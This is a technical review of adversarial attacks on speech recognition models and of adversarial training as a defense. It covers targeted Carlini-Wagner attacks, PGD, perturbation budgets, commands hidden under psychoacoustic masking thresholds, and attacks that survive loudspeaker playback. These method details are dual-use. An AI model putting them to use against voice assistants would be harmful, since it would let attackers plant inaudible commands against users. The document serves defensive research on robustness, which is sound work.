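# Adversarial training of automatic speech recognition models

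## Speech recognizers, transcription attacks and the training objective

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Neural networks now do most of this work, in voice assistants, dictation software and captioning. As with networks that classify images, someone who knows how a speech recognition network computes its output can calculate a small change to the input that produces a different transcript. The change is faint noise added to the recording, and the new transcript can be a whole sentence that nobody spoke. Researchers call the altered recording an adversarial example.

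Adversarial training is one defense against transcription attacks. During training, the developer repeatedly computes attacks against the model and teaches it to transcribe the attacked audio as what the speaker actually said. The method came to speech from image classification, where the output is a single label. A speech recognizer outputs a sentence of unknown length, so attacking it and measuring the damage require different methods.

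### From waveform to text

A recognizer receives audio as a list of numbers. At the common rate of 16,000 samples per second, a three-second command is 48,000 numbers. Most systems first compress this list into log-mel features. They cut the waveform into short overlapping windows and take the Fourier transform of each to get the energy at every frequency. They then add up the energy within bands on the mel scale, whose spacing follows human hearing, and take the logarithm of each sum. *A Comparative Analysis on ASR System Combination* (Bayoumi, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) uses typical settings for some of its models: 25-millisecond windows, a new window every 10 milliseconds, and 80 bands. With these settings, the three-second command becomes about 300 frames of 80 numbers each. All of these steps have usable derivatives, so an attacker can trace how the transcript depends on each audio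 sample.

A large neural network, the encoder, then turns the frames into a shorter sequence of vectors. The training data pair audio with text but do not mark which frames belong to which letter. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) sorts modern recognizers by how they get from the vectors to text without that information. Three designs matter for research on attacks.

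A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) recognizer assigns a probability to each letter and to a blank symbol at every encoder frame. Merging consecutive repeats and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so "s--ee-ee--", where dashes are blanks, becomes "see". Many frame sequences yield the same text, and the CTC loss sums their probabilities.

An attention encoder-decoder, such as OpenAI's Whisper, generates the transcript one token (a letter or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it averages all the encoder's vectors, weighted by their relevance, and predicts the next token from that average and the tokens it has already generated. It stops when it generates an end-of-sentence token.

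A hybrid recognizer puts a neural network inside the older architecture. The network estimates which speech sound is being spoken in each frame. The recognizer then turns these estimates into words through a search that uses a hidden Markov model (a statistical model of how sounds follow one another), a pronunciation dictionary and a language model.

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference transcript. Bayoumi and colleagues trained all three designs on the same 960 hours of audiobooks. The error rates on the harder test recordings were fairly close, at 6.6% for CTC, 6.0% to 6.5% for two hybrids and 5.4% for an attention model. The attention model was somewhat larger but did not use the external language model that helped the others.

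CTC models are still in use, though hybrids have faded. Among the open models on its public ranking as of March 2026, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) counted 32 attention-based transformer decoders, 26 CTC decoders, 12 large language models used as decoders, and 8 transducers, which are a relative of CTC that also takes the text so far into account. CTC models are less accurate, with the best in 34th place, but they are very fast. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes a CTC system with only 470 million parameters that was the fastest on that leaderboard in September 2026. So the older attack experiments, most of which used CTC models, still concern a kind of system that people deploy.

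### What attackers want and what they know

A targeted attack tries to make the system produce a transcript the attacker has chosen. Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications*, imagine a patient asking for medical help and added noise causing the system to write that all is well. An untargeted attack only has to make the transcript wrong. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, considered untargeted attacks on speech mostly uninteresting because an attacker gains little from making the system write "sentense" instead of "sentence".

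That judgment now looks too quick, because untargeted attacks can do far more damage than a misspelling. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives an example in which Whisper Large transcribes a ten-word sentence about a walk in a park as rambling text about the Olympics and people having fun. The WER is 250%, which is possible because every inserted word counts as an error. Other attacks fall between targeted and untargeted. *Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (2025) studies short snippets of sound that an attacker can put in front of almost any recording to make Whisper emit its end-of-sentence token at once and transcribe nothing.

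The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the aim. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker lacks them and often attacks their own surrogate model, hoping the result also fools the target. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. In *Houdini* (2017), Cisse, Neverova and colleagues made adversarial audio on their own CTC model, played it to an Android phone and showed a few badly garbled transcripts from Google Voice. Yet in *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), four black-box methods, all computed on CTC surrogates, left the WER of a small Whisper model within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. A recognizer may withstand such transferred attacks simply because its architecture differs from the surrogate's, so withstanding them is weak evidence that it would withstand a white-box attack.

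An adaptive attacker knows the defense and accounts for it when computing the attack. If the defender puts a noise filter in front of the recognizer, for example, the attacker differentiates through the filter and the recognizer together. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) evaluates every defense against adaptive attacks, as the worst case. A defense tested only against attackers who don't account for it can score well merely because it makes gradients hard for them to compute.

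### An arbitrary sentence on demand

In 2017 it was unclear whether a small change to existing speech could make a neural recognizer output a sentence of the attacker's choice. Cisse and colleagues had produced untargeted adversarial audio that listeners could barely tell from the originals. Their targeted attacks worked only roughly, and only when the target phrase sounded similar to the original. For example, when they altered a recording of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" to be transcribed as "a green thank saint frenzier", the model wrote "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded quite different, the transcription was wrong but didn't particularly resemble the target. They concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder in speech than in vision.

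There were reasons to think speech recognizers would be harder to attack than image classifiers. An image classifier has one output for each label, and the attacker raises the output for the target label, but a recognizer has exponentially many possible transcripts and uses a search to turn its frame-by-frame probabilities into the final text. The attacker's gradient also has to pass back through the feature extraction, which earlier researchers had found difficult.

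Carlini and Wagner attacked DeepSpeech, a CTC recognizer, in Mozilla's implementation and with full access to its weights. They treated the noise $\delta$ as the thing to optimize. For a recording $x$ and a target sentence $t$ they solved

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(x+\delta,\,t)\quad\text{such that}\quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta)\le\tau .$$

The first term keeps the noise small, the second makes the target sentence likely, and $c$ sets the balance between them. The constraint caps the loudness of the noise relative to the speech at $\tau$. Whenever the optimizer found noise that produced the target sentence, the attack lowered $\tau$ and continued from there, until the optimizer found no more such noise. Each run took up to 5,000 gradient steps over the entire recording, whereas earlier work on hidden voice commands built its sounds frame by frame.

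They tried this on 100 clips from the Common Voice collection, with ten random wrong sentences for each. Every attempt produced the target sentence to the letter. The mean distortion was −31 dB, which puts the peak of the noise at about 3% of the peak of the speech. In 95% of cases the distortion was between −15 and −45 dB, and the noise is noticeable at the louder end of that range. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes each when the card processed ten at once.

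Variants of the method also made the recognizer transcribe clips of classical music as sentences, at a mean distortion of −20 dB. Silence was the easiest target, since noise below −45 dB was enough to make the recognizer transcribe nothing. A refined loss function reduced the mean distortion for ordinary sentences to −38 dB, but only against a recognizer that picks the most likely symbol in each frame without a wider search.

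Adding a little random noise to the basic 2018 examples stopped them from working, and none worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone. Later work has tried to make over-the-air attacks possible, including Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026). But for defenders, the main finding from 2018 was that a white-box attack could make an undefended recognizer output any text.

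### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a recording, $y$ its correct transcript, $\mathcal{D}$ the data distribution and $L$ the recognizer's loss. The set $\mathcal{S}$, called the perturbation budget, contains every change the attacker may make to the recording. A common choice lets each audio sample change by at most $\varepsilon$. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted noise that most increases the loss on the correct transcript under the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights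 to keep the loss low even with this noise added.

The formula is attractive because a good solution would guarantee robustness within the budget $\mathcal{S}$. If the loss stays low for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$, the correct transcript stays likely under all of them, and no other transcript can become more likely than it. This covers targeted attacks too, although the formula doesn't include a target. The guarantee doesn't extend to noise outside $\mathcal{S}$.

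The difficulty is the inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a deep network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) approximates it in one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

If the loss were a straight slope around $x$, the most harmful permitted change would move every sample by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and that is what the formula does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does not trust the slope so far. It takes a small step of size $\alpha$, computes a new gradient, and repeats:

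$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\big)\Big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings the audio back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the attacker's sentence and the plus sign with a minus, so that the steps make that sentence more likely. PGD-7 is PGD with seven steps.

The number of gradient steps strongly affects how well an attack on a speech recognizer works. Carlini and Wagner found that a single gradient step lowers the loss for the target sentence at first but then stalls well short of success, which they attributed to the non-linearity of the feature extraction and the recurrent network. The hybrid recognizer of Joshi and colleagues had a WER of 4.5% on clean speech. Targeted attacks with the same limit, $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raised the error against the true words to 11.6% with FGSM,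 63.6% with PGD-7 and 97.8% with 500 steps. Training or testing against FGSM alone therefore covers only a small part of the threat.

To investigate whether PGD comes close enough to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence came from two small image datasets, and on the harder one, CIFAR10, their trained network classified only 46% of attacked images correctly. For the outer problem, they computed the attacked input and then took an ordinary training step on it.

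### Two other methods with the same name

In the speech literature, "adversarial training" often refers to domain-adversarial training, which is a different technique from the one covered in this report. In domain-adversarial training, a second network tries to predict, for example, the speaker's accent from the recognizer's internal features, while the recognizer learns features that make this impossible. A gradient reversal layer connects the two networks. As *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Adversarial Learning for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018) defines it, the layer passes features forward unchanged, then flips the sign of the gradient and scales it in the backward pass. *Domain Adversarial Training for Accented Speech Recognition* (2018) calls the technique simply "adversarial training", and *Best of Both Worlds* (2021), which applies it to a CTC recognizer, even describes it as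 a "min-max" optimization.

"Adversarial training" can also refer to the use of generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces data and a discriminator is trained to distinguish it from real data. *Robust Speech Recognition Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used this objective to help a recognizer handle speech from distant microphones, and *Boosting Noise Robustness of Acoustic Model via Deep Adversarial Training* (2018) used it to help with noise. In *Exploring Speech Enhancement with Generative Adversarial Networks for Robust Speech Recognition*, Donahue, Li and Prabhavalkar (2017) used a generator to clean up log-mel features. This alone did worse than training on varied noisy speech, but when they added the cleaned features to the noisy ones and retrained, WER fell by 7% relative to that baseline.

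These methods deal with accents, rooms and background noise, which do not adapt to the model. The developer trains a second network alongside the recognizer as its adversary, but does not search for the noise that would harm the recognizer most. The objective of Mądry and colleagues requires such a search, since it maximizes the recognizer's loss over changes to the audio.

### Three error rates

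Evaluating a speech recognizer under attack requires three word error rates (WERs), which Joshi and colleagues present together. For an image classifier, a single accuracy figure covers much of what matters. Benign WER compares the transcript of unattacked audio with what the speaker said. Ground-truth WER makes the same comparison for attacked audio. Target WER compares the transcript of attacked audio with the sentence the attacker wanted. A defender wants low benign and ground-truth WERs and a high target WER.

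Suppose someone says "please turn the kitchen lights off at nine", and the attacker wants the recognizer to transcribe it as "send all my savings to this new account". The two sentences have eight words each and none in common.

| Situation | Transcript | WER against the speech | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | please turn the kitchen light off at nine | 12.5% (benign) | – |
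| Attack, no defense | send all my savings to this new account | 100% (ground-truth) | 0% (target) |
| Attack, weak defense | police turn a chicken light soft and mine | 87.5% (ground-truth) | 100% (target) |
| Attack, good defense | please turn the kitchen light off at nine | 12.5% (ground-truth) | 100% (target) |

The weak defense stops the theft completely, and its target WER is as high as the good defense's. But seven of the eight words in the speaker's command are transcribed incorrectly.

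Real systems fall in that third row. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned their hybrid recognizer on PGD-7 attacks, added slight random noise to its input, and then attacked it on 100 recordings with 500 steps at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Target WER rose from 41% without the defense to 91% with it, so the attacker's sentences rarely came through. Ground-truth WER fell only from 98% to 69%. The defense is a real gain for a bank that fears forged commands, but the transcripts are still too inaccurate for a person who needs to use them.

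Target WER can also be high for a system with no defense. In the same experiments, it stayed above 90% for every system under FGSM and PGD-7, including the undefended one, because these attacks take too few steps to produce a new sentence. A high target WER is evidence for a defense only if the same attack produces its target sentence when the defense is absent.

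## How much an attacker may change the audio

An error rate under attack is hard to interpret without knowing the perturbation budget. Joshi and colleagues' defended recognizer still had a ground-truth WER of 69% when attacks could change each audio sample by up to 0.01. This weakness is more serious if people can't hear a change of that size than if it sounds like loud static.

Researchers limit the attacker's changes either with simple arithmetic on the waveform or with a model of human hearing. The arithmetic is much easier to compute, but it only roughly reflects what people hear.

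### Limits on the waveform

The formulas below assume audio samples between −1 and 1. Some papers use the 16-bit integers stored in audio files, which go up to 32,767, so a limit of 2,000 in those papers is about 0.06 here.

The simplest budget, the cap $\varepsilon$ on each sample, is a limit on the $L_\infty$ norm of the noise:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon .$$

The attacker may use the full $\varepsilon$ on every sample at once, as FGSM does.

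An $L_2$ budget limits the total energy of the noise over the recording:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le R .$$

Szurley and Kolter (2019), in *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, chose this budget because it lets the attacker put loud noise in one part of the audio and none elsewhere.

The $L_2$ norm grows with the length of the utterance because it adds up squares over all samples without averaging them. Noise with a root-mean-square (RMS) amplitude of $r$ over $n$ samples has a norm of $r\sqrt{n}$. Noise of the same amplitude has twice the norm in a recording four times as long, so a fixed $R$ is stricter for longer recordings. This affects randomized smoothing, a defense that runs the recognizer on several noisy copies of the input. Its mathematical guarantee covers attacks with a bounded $L_2$ norm, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech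 Recognition Systems* (2021), so the same guarantee covers less noise per sample in a longer recording.

A signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) budget removes the dependence on length by comparing the noise with the speech:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}\ge S,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \|\delta\|_2\le\|x\|_2\,10^{-S/20}.$$

Olivier and Raj (2021) point out in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* that the $L_2$ norms of the speech and the noise both grow with $\sqrt{n}$, so the recording's length cancels out of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). An SNR budget is thus an $L_2$ budget with a different radius for each recording. Raising the required SNR by 20 dB divides the permitted noise amplitude by ten.

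We can convert between the budgets for a specific utterance. A 10-second utterance at 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 samples. If its RMS amplitude is 0.05, its $L_2$ norm is $0.05 \times \sqrt{160{,}000} = 0.05 \times 400 = 20$. Noise that reaches the cap $\varepsilon$ on every sample has an $L_2$ norm of $400\varepsilon$, which gives the lowest SNR the cap allows.

| Cap per sample | Largest norm of the noise | Worst-case SNR | Likely impression |
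|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 34 dB | inaudible or nearly so |
| 0.01 | 4 | 14 dB | clearly audible |
| 0.1 | 40 | −6 dB | noise stronger than the speech |

The last column is based on rules of thumb and a few experiments. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) estimate that noise becomes imperceptible at an SNR of 30 to 40 dB and does not yet disturb comprehension at 20 dB, though they call both thresholds approximate. For the middle row, the nearest evidence is *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* by Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018). Their attacks without a hearing model had an SNR of about 16 dB, and listeners gave attacks of this kind the lowest quality ratings in the test. For the bottom row, *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2021),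 which concerns speaker recognition, describes a cap of 0.1 as very perceptible, because most samples of a speech recording are close to zero.

For speech this loud, the cap of 0.01 that Joshi and colleagues used allows noise that anyone would notice. In a quieter recording, the same cap allows even more noise relative to the speech. If the RMS amplitude is 0.01, even a cap of 0.001 lets the SNR fall as low as 20 dB. One remedy is to choose an SNR first and derive a separate cap for each utterance, as Olivier and Raj did for their PGD attacks in 2021. For the example recording, a cap of 0.0016 keeps the SNR at 30 dB or above.

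A recording with a high overall signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) can contain a loud burst of noise. At 30 dB, the noise has a thousandth of the energy of the speech. If the attacker puts all that energy into 10 milliseconds of a 10-second recording, a thousandth of its duration, the noise there is as strong as the speech is on average. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports a segmental SNR, which averages the ratios of many short frames and agrees better with human hearing.

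Decibel figures from different papers may also measure different things. The −31 dB that Carlini and Wagner reported is the ratio of the noise's peak to the speech's peak. They liken it to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. Speech is far below its peak most of the time, but noise can stay close to its cap throughout. If the example recording peaks at 0.5, a cap 31 dB lower is 0.014, and the SNR could be as low as 11 dB. The actual noise was probably weaker than this worst case, since the attack also minimized its energy. Olivier and Raj (2021) nevertheless confused the two measures when they described these results as SNRs of 30 to 40 dB.

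### Noise under the masking threshold

Szurley and Kolter explain that the ear is most sensitive between about 2 and 5 kHz, and that noise near the ends of its range must be much more intense to be heard. Intensity also has to rise eightfold for a sound to seem twice as loud, according to *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020).

The most useful effect for an attacker is masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. MP3 compression uses a hearing model that accounts for masking to select which parts of a recording to discard. Schönherr and colleagues used the same model to choose where an attack can add noise. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar model and describes the calculation in detail.

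Qin and colleagues cut the clean recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples that start 512 samples apart. They compute the power at each frequency in decibels and shift the scale so that the loudest frequency in the window is at 96 dB. The shift is necessary because an audio file does not determine how loudly someone will play it.

The calculation then finds the maskers, which are the frequencies that can hide others. A masker must be a local peak in the spectrum and loud enough to hear in a silent room. It must also be the strongest component within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides the main range of hearing into 24 bands that match the ear's frequency resolution. Noise-like maskers hide more than pure tones do, but the calculation treats every masker as a tone so as not to overestimate how much it hides.

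**Threshold per frequency.** Each masker hides sounds up to a level that is highest at its own frequency and falls off on both sides. Below the masker it falls by 27 dB per Bark. Above the masker it falls more slowly if the masker is louder than 40 dB. By these formulas, an 80 dB masker at 1 kHz hides noise of up to about 72 dB at 1 kHz, 59 dB one Bark higher and only 45 dB one Bark lower. The overall threshold $\theta_x(k)$ at frequency $k$ adds up the power of the individual thresholds $T_j(k)$ and of the quietest audible sound $A(k)$:

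$$\theta_x(k)=10\log_{10}\Big[10^{A(k)/10}+\sum_j 10^{T_j(k)/10}\Big].$$

**Penalty.** With $\bar p_\delta(k)$ as the level of the noise on the same decibel scale, and $K$ frequencies per window, the attack adds a penalty to the recognizer's loss on the target sentence:

$$\ell_\theta(x,\delta)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\max\{\bar p_\delta(k)-\theta_x(k),\,0\}.$$

Noise below the threshold costs nothing, however much energy it has. Noise above it costs more the further it sticks out.

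Qin and colleagues found it hard to minimize this penalty from the start, because pushing large noise under the threshold conflicts with fooling the recognizer. So for the first 1,000 steps they capped the change to each audio sample, lowering the cap whenever the attack succeeded. They then dropped the cap and ran another 4,000 steps with the penalty. During these steps they regularly checked whether the recognizer output the target sentence, and raised the penalty's weight by 20% if it did or lowered it by 20% if it did not. The attack made Lingvo, an attention encoder-decoder, output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried.

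Schönherr and colleagues attacked a hybrid recognizer built with the Kaldi toolkit and handled the threshold differently. At each step, they calculated how far the noise was below the threshold at every time and frequency, and added an allowance of $\lambda$ decibels. They converted the result to a factor between zero and one and multiplied the gradient by it. The factor was zero where no room remained, so the step added no noise there. A second, fixed factor steered the noise toward times and frequencies where the threshold was high.

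Respecting the hearing thresholds made the attack harder. After 500 steps, target WER was 1.4% for the basic attack and 64% with the thresholds and an allowance of 20 dB. Aligning the sounds of the target sentence with the parts of the recording they fit best lowered the 64% to 36%. With no allowance, target WER was 138%. More steps helped. In runs of up to 5,000 steps with different recordings and sentences, at least 91 of 100 attempts succeeded at every allowance the researchers tested. Even with no allowance, some noise exceeded the threshold, partly because a change at one frequency spills over into neighboring frequencies. So neither attack enforces masking as strictly as clipping enforces a sample cap.

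### What listeners heard

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and dropped three who failed questions with obvious answers. The test used 100 recordings. Each person wore headphones, did 20 comparisons of one type and could replay the clips. As a baseline, the researchers made attacks for the same sentences with Carlini and Wagner's method.

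| Task | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear one clip: "it contains noise" | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Hear the original and the attack: choose the original as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |
| Hear the original and a second clip: "they are identical" | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The first task is closest to a real attack, in which the victim hears only one version. In that task, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. But when listeners could compare the attack with the original, they picked the original 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. "Imperceptible" is therefore fair for someone who hears the audio once and has no reason to be suspicious. It does not describe the versions that also had to work with simulated room echoes, in which listeners reported noise 83% of the time.

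Schönherr and colleagues first tested whether their noise interfered with understanding. In a soundproofed room, 22 non-native speakers of English transcribed nine original recordings, nine attacked ones and three clips of the added noise alone. Their WER was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the attacks. Nobody recognized speech in the noise alone or picked up the hidden sentences. This shows that the attack left the speech intelligible and the command hidden, but it doesn't show whether listeners noticed the noise, since people can understand speech through noise they notice.

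A second test measured audio quality. Thirty people compared versions of nine clips (three each of speech, music and birdsong) with the original and rated them from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded three people who could not reliably identify the best and worst versions. Attacks that used hearing thresholds to mask the noise scored significantly higher than attacks that did not, but the original usually scored higher still. The masked attacks often came close to the original in only one of the birdsong tests. Listeners could therefore detect the masked noise, but they had the original for comparison, which a victim would not.

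Szurley and Kolter evaluated sound quality with PESQ, an automatic score from 0.5 to 4.5 that estimates how a person would rate speech, and used no listeners. Their attack on DeepSpeech kept an $L_2$ cap and added a penalty that weights the noise at each frequency according to the masking threshold. The attack made DeepSpeech transcribe all 100 recordings as "open the door", with or without the penalty. The penalty raised PESQ from 3.3 to 4.0, even though the SNR fell from 27.9 to 24.1 dB.

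The noise had become stronger but, by this score, less noticeable. The attack spread its noise almost evenly across frequencies until the penalty was added, which moved the noise to frequencies where it could be stronger without becoming audible. A developer therefore cannot determine from the SNR alone whether people would hear an attack.

### The budget in the training loop

For budgets on the waveform, the projection step of PGD is exact and takes almost no time, which makes these budgets convenient for training. With a sample cap, the step clips each value of the noise to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With an SNR budget, it scales down all of the noise if its norm is too large.

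A masking threshold has no equally simple projection. With Qin and colleagues' windows, most samples belong to four overlapping windows, so turning down one frequency in one window also changes the others. They use a penalty instead, but pushing the noise under the threshold this way takes many steps. The full attack takes 5,000 gradient steps per recording, about 700 times as many as PGD-7. Schönherr and colleagues' 500-step attack took just under two minutes for ten seconds of audio on a six-core processor. At that rate, one pass over the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a standard collection of audiobook recordings, would take about 480 days. Graphics cards would be much faster, but training makes several passes and has to recompute the attacks as the weights change.

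The masking calculation itself would add much less. The threshold depends only on the clean recording, so all three attacks compute it once, before the first step. A training program could also compute it once and store it, unless the program varies the clean audio at random. Each inner step would then need a Fourier transform of the noise, a comparison with the stored threshold and a gradient through both. That should take little computation compared with a forward and backward pass through a large recognizer.

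Training also does not need a finished attack that produces a chosen sentence, so a developer could stop the attack after a few steps. However, much of the noise might still be above the threshold at that point, and the model would then be training on audible attacks. Szurley and Kolter's fixed frequency weights might suit short attacks better, since they turn the hearing limit into a weighted $L_2$ norm.

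None of the three masking papers trains a recognizer on such a budget. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, come closer, but they trained with an SNR budget of 30 dB and used masking in only one of their test attacks. Their models also classify speech by keyword, intent, speaker or emotion rather than transcribe it. These experiments therefore don't show how well a recognizer would do after training on a masking budget.

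A 30 dB budget excludes much of the noise that masking can hide. Szurley and Kolter's masked attacks had an SNR of 24 dB, and those of Schönherr and colleagues had about 18 to 22 dB. A developer could include these attacks by training with an 18 dB budget. But that would be harder for the model than resisting masked attacks alone, because it would also have to withstand every other kind of noise at 18 dB, including noise that any listener would notice.

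Testing masked attacks within an SNR limit does not close this gap. Mousavi and colleagues kept all their test attacks at an SNR of 30 dB, so the masked attack had to meet two limits, which made it weaker. One of their defended models recognized 79.5% of keywords under the masked attack and 69.5% under AutoPGD, an automated form of PGD. The higher figure is not evidence that the model is robust to masked noise louder than the SNR limit allows.

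### Budgets in 2026

Mousavi and colleagues chose 30 dB, following earlier attacks on speech recognizers with self-supervised pretraining. This level lies at the edge of the range that Olivier and Raj consider imperceptible. Attacks at 30 dB cut the accuracy of an undefended keyword classifier built on Wav2Vec2, a pretrained speech model, from 95.2% to 5.5%. Mousavi and colleagues also varied the budget from 24 to 36 dB in steps of 3 dB, which shows how quickly a defense weakens as the noise grows.

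Targeted attacks that keep lowering the noise, such as Carlini and Wagner's, have no fixed budget, so the SNR is a result of the experiment. In Olivier and Raj's 2022 tests, that attack succeeded on every recording at an SNR of 40 dB against a transformer-based CTC model. Against an older attention model with recurrent layers, it needed louder noise, at an SNR of 14 dB, and still failed on a third of the recordings.

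Pizarro and colleagues also attack in this way, using Carlini and Wagner's attack and a version of it with a masking penalty, with 4,000 steps per recording. A defender can succeed against such attacks by forcing the attacker to add noise loud enough for people to notice, even if the model eventually transcribes the attacker's sentence.

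## Attacks played through loudspeakers and sounds that work on any utterance

A perturbation budget limits changes to a digital file that reaches the recognizer intact. An attacker targeting a voice assistant in another person's room has to play the sound aloud, and playback changes every sample. The attacker also often doesn't know what the victim will say. Researchers have dealt with both problems similarly, by optimizing a sound to work on average over many rooms or many utterances.

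### What playback does to the noise

A loudspeaker reproduces only some frequencies and distorts audio that exceeds its range. Microphones often remove frequencies that people can't hear, and many recognizers then apply a low-pass filter, according to Abdullah and colleagues. Any part of the attack at the removed frequencies is lost.

The room does more damage. Sound reaches the microphone directly and also by way of the walls, furniture and people, a little later and weaker each time. The impulse response $h$ describes all of these paths at once. It is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. For any other sound, the recording is the convolution of that sound with $h$, plus background noise $w$:

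$$r(n)=\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}h(m)\,\big[x(n-m)+\delta(n-m)\big]+w(n).$$

Every recorded sample is thus a mixture of $M$ played samples. At 16,000 samples per second, half a second of echo makes $M$ about 8,000. The attacker chose the values of $\delta$ to have a particular combined effect, but the room mixes them in proportions the attacker did not choose. Moving the microphone changes those proportions, so the attacker can't predict $h$ exactly.

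### Averaging over rooms

Expectation over transformation (EOT) replaces the one unknown room with a distribution of possible rooms. Athalye and colleagues developed it for images, and used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from almost every angle. For audio, the attacker looks for noise that makes the target sentence $t$ likely on average:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathbb{E}_{h,w}\Big[L\big(\theta,\;h*(x+\delta)+w,\;t\big)\Big].$$

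Here $*$ stands for convolution. Nobody can compute the average over all rooms exactly, so the attacker draws $K$ rooms at random and averages their gradients:

$$g=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L\big(\theta,\;h_k*(x+\delta)+w_k,\;t\big).$$

Convolution is easy to differentiate, but each room produces a different recording. Because the recognizer is not linear, the attacker can't average the recordings and process the result once. Each room needs its own forward and backward pass through the whole network, so a gradient over ten rooms takes ten times as much computation. With one room per step, each gradient takes no more computation than usual but reflects only that room, so the attack needs more steps to find noise that works in all of them.

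In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) sampled a new simulated room every ten gradient steps. An attack on ten seconds of audio took up to 80 minutes on a server processor with 512 samples of simulated echo, and about four times as long with 8,192.

### Simulated rooms and real ones

Qin and colleagues tested their echo-resistant attacks on Lingvo only in simulation. Their software computed impulse responses from the size of a room, the positions of the source and microphone, and the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 dB. The attack picked one random room at each gradient step and lowered the cap on the noise as long as the recognizer output the target sentence in a single random room. It then raised the cap slightly and continued until the attack worked in a set of random rooms. A higher cap made the attack more robust but easier to hear.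 Qin and colleagues state that they did not fully achieve their goal of an attack that works over the air.

In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) played their attacks through a real loudspeaker. They hid three short phrases, "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google", in four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song. The optimization included 615 impulse responses from existing databases, random background noise, and a filter that limited the attack to between 1 and 4 kHz. They played the clips to DeepSpeech in a meeting room, with a small portable loudspeaker half a meter from the microphone, and also broadcast them to an FM radio in the same room.

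For all six combinations of clip and phrase, Yakura and Sakuma found a version that worked ten times out of ten by both routes. The noise was loud, at SNRs of 0.2 to 13.4 dB. At 0.2 dB, the noise has almost as much power as the music. For each combination, they played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. The perfect score depends on this selection, so an attacker who can't test versions this way should expect a lower success rate.

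They also removed parts of the simulation to see which ones mattered for "hello world". No single part was enough to produce a working attack. The filter and background noise together worked without impulse responses, but the SNR was about −4 dB for both clips. Adding the impulse responses, which simulate echo, raised it to 9.3 dB for the cello and 11.8 dB for the song, so the adversarial noise could be about 14 to 16 dB quieter.

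In a listening test with 25 people per music clip, between 32% and 56% noticed something abnormal, but nobody made out the hidden phrase. Even when listeners chose from a list of eight phrases, at most 8% picked the right one.

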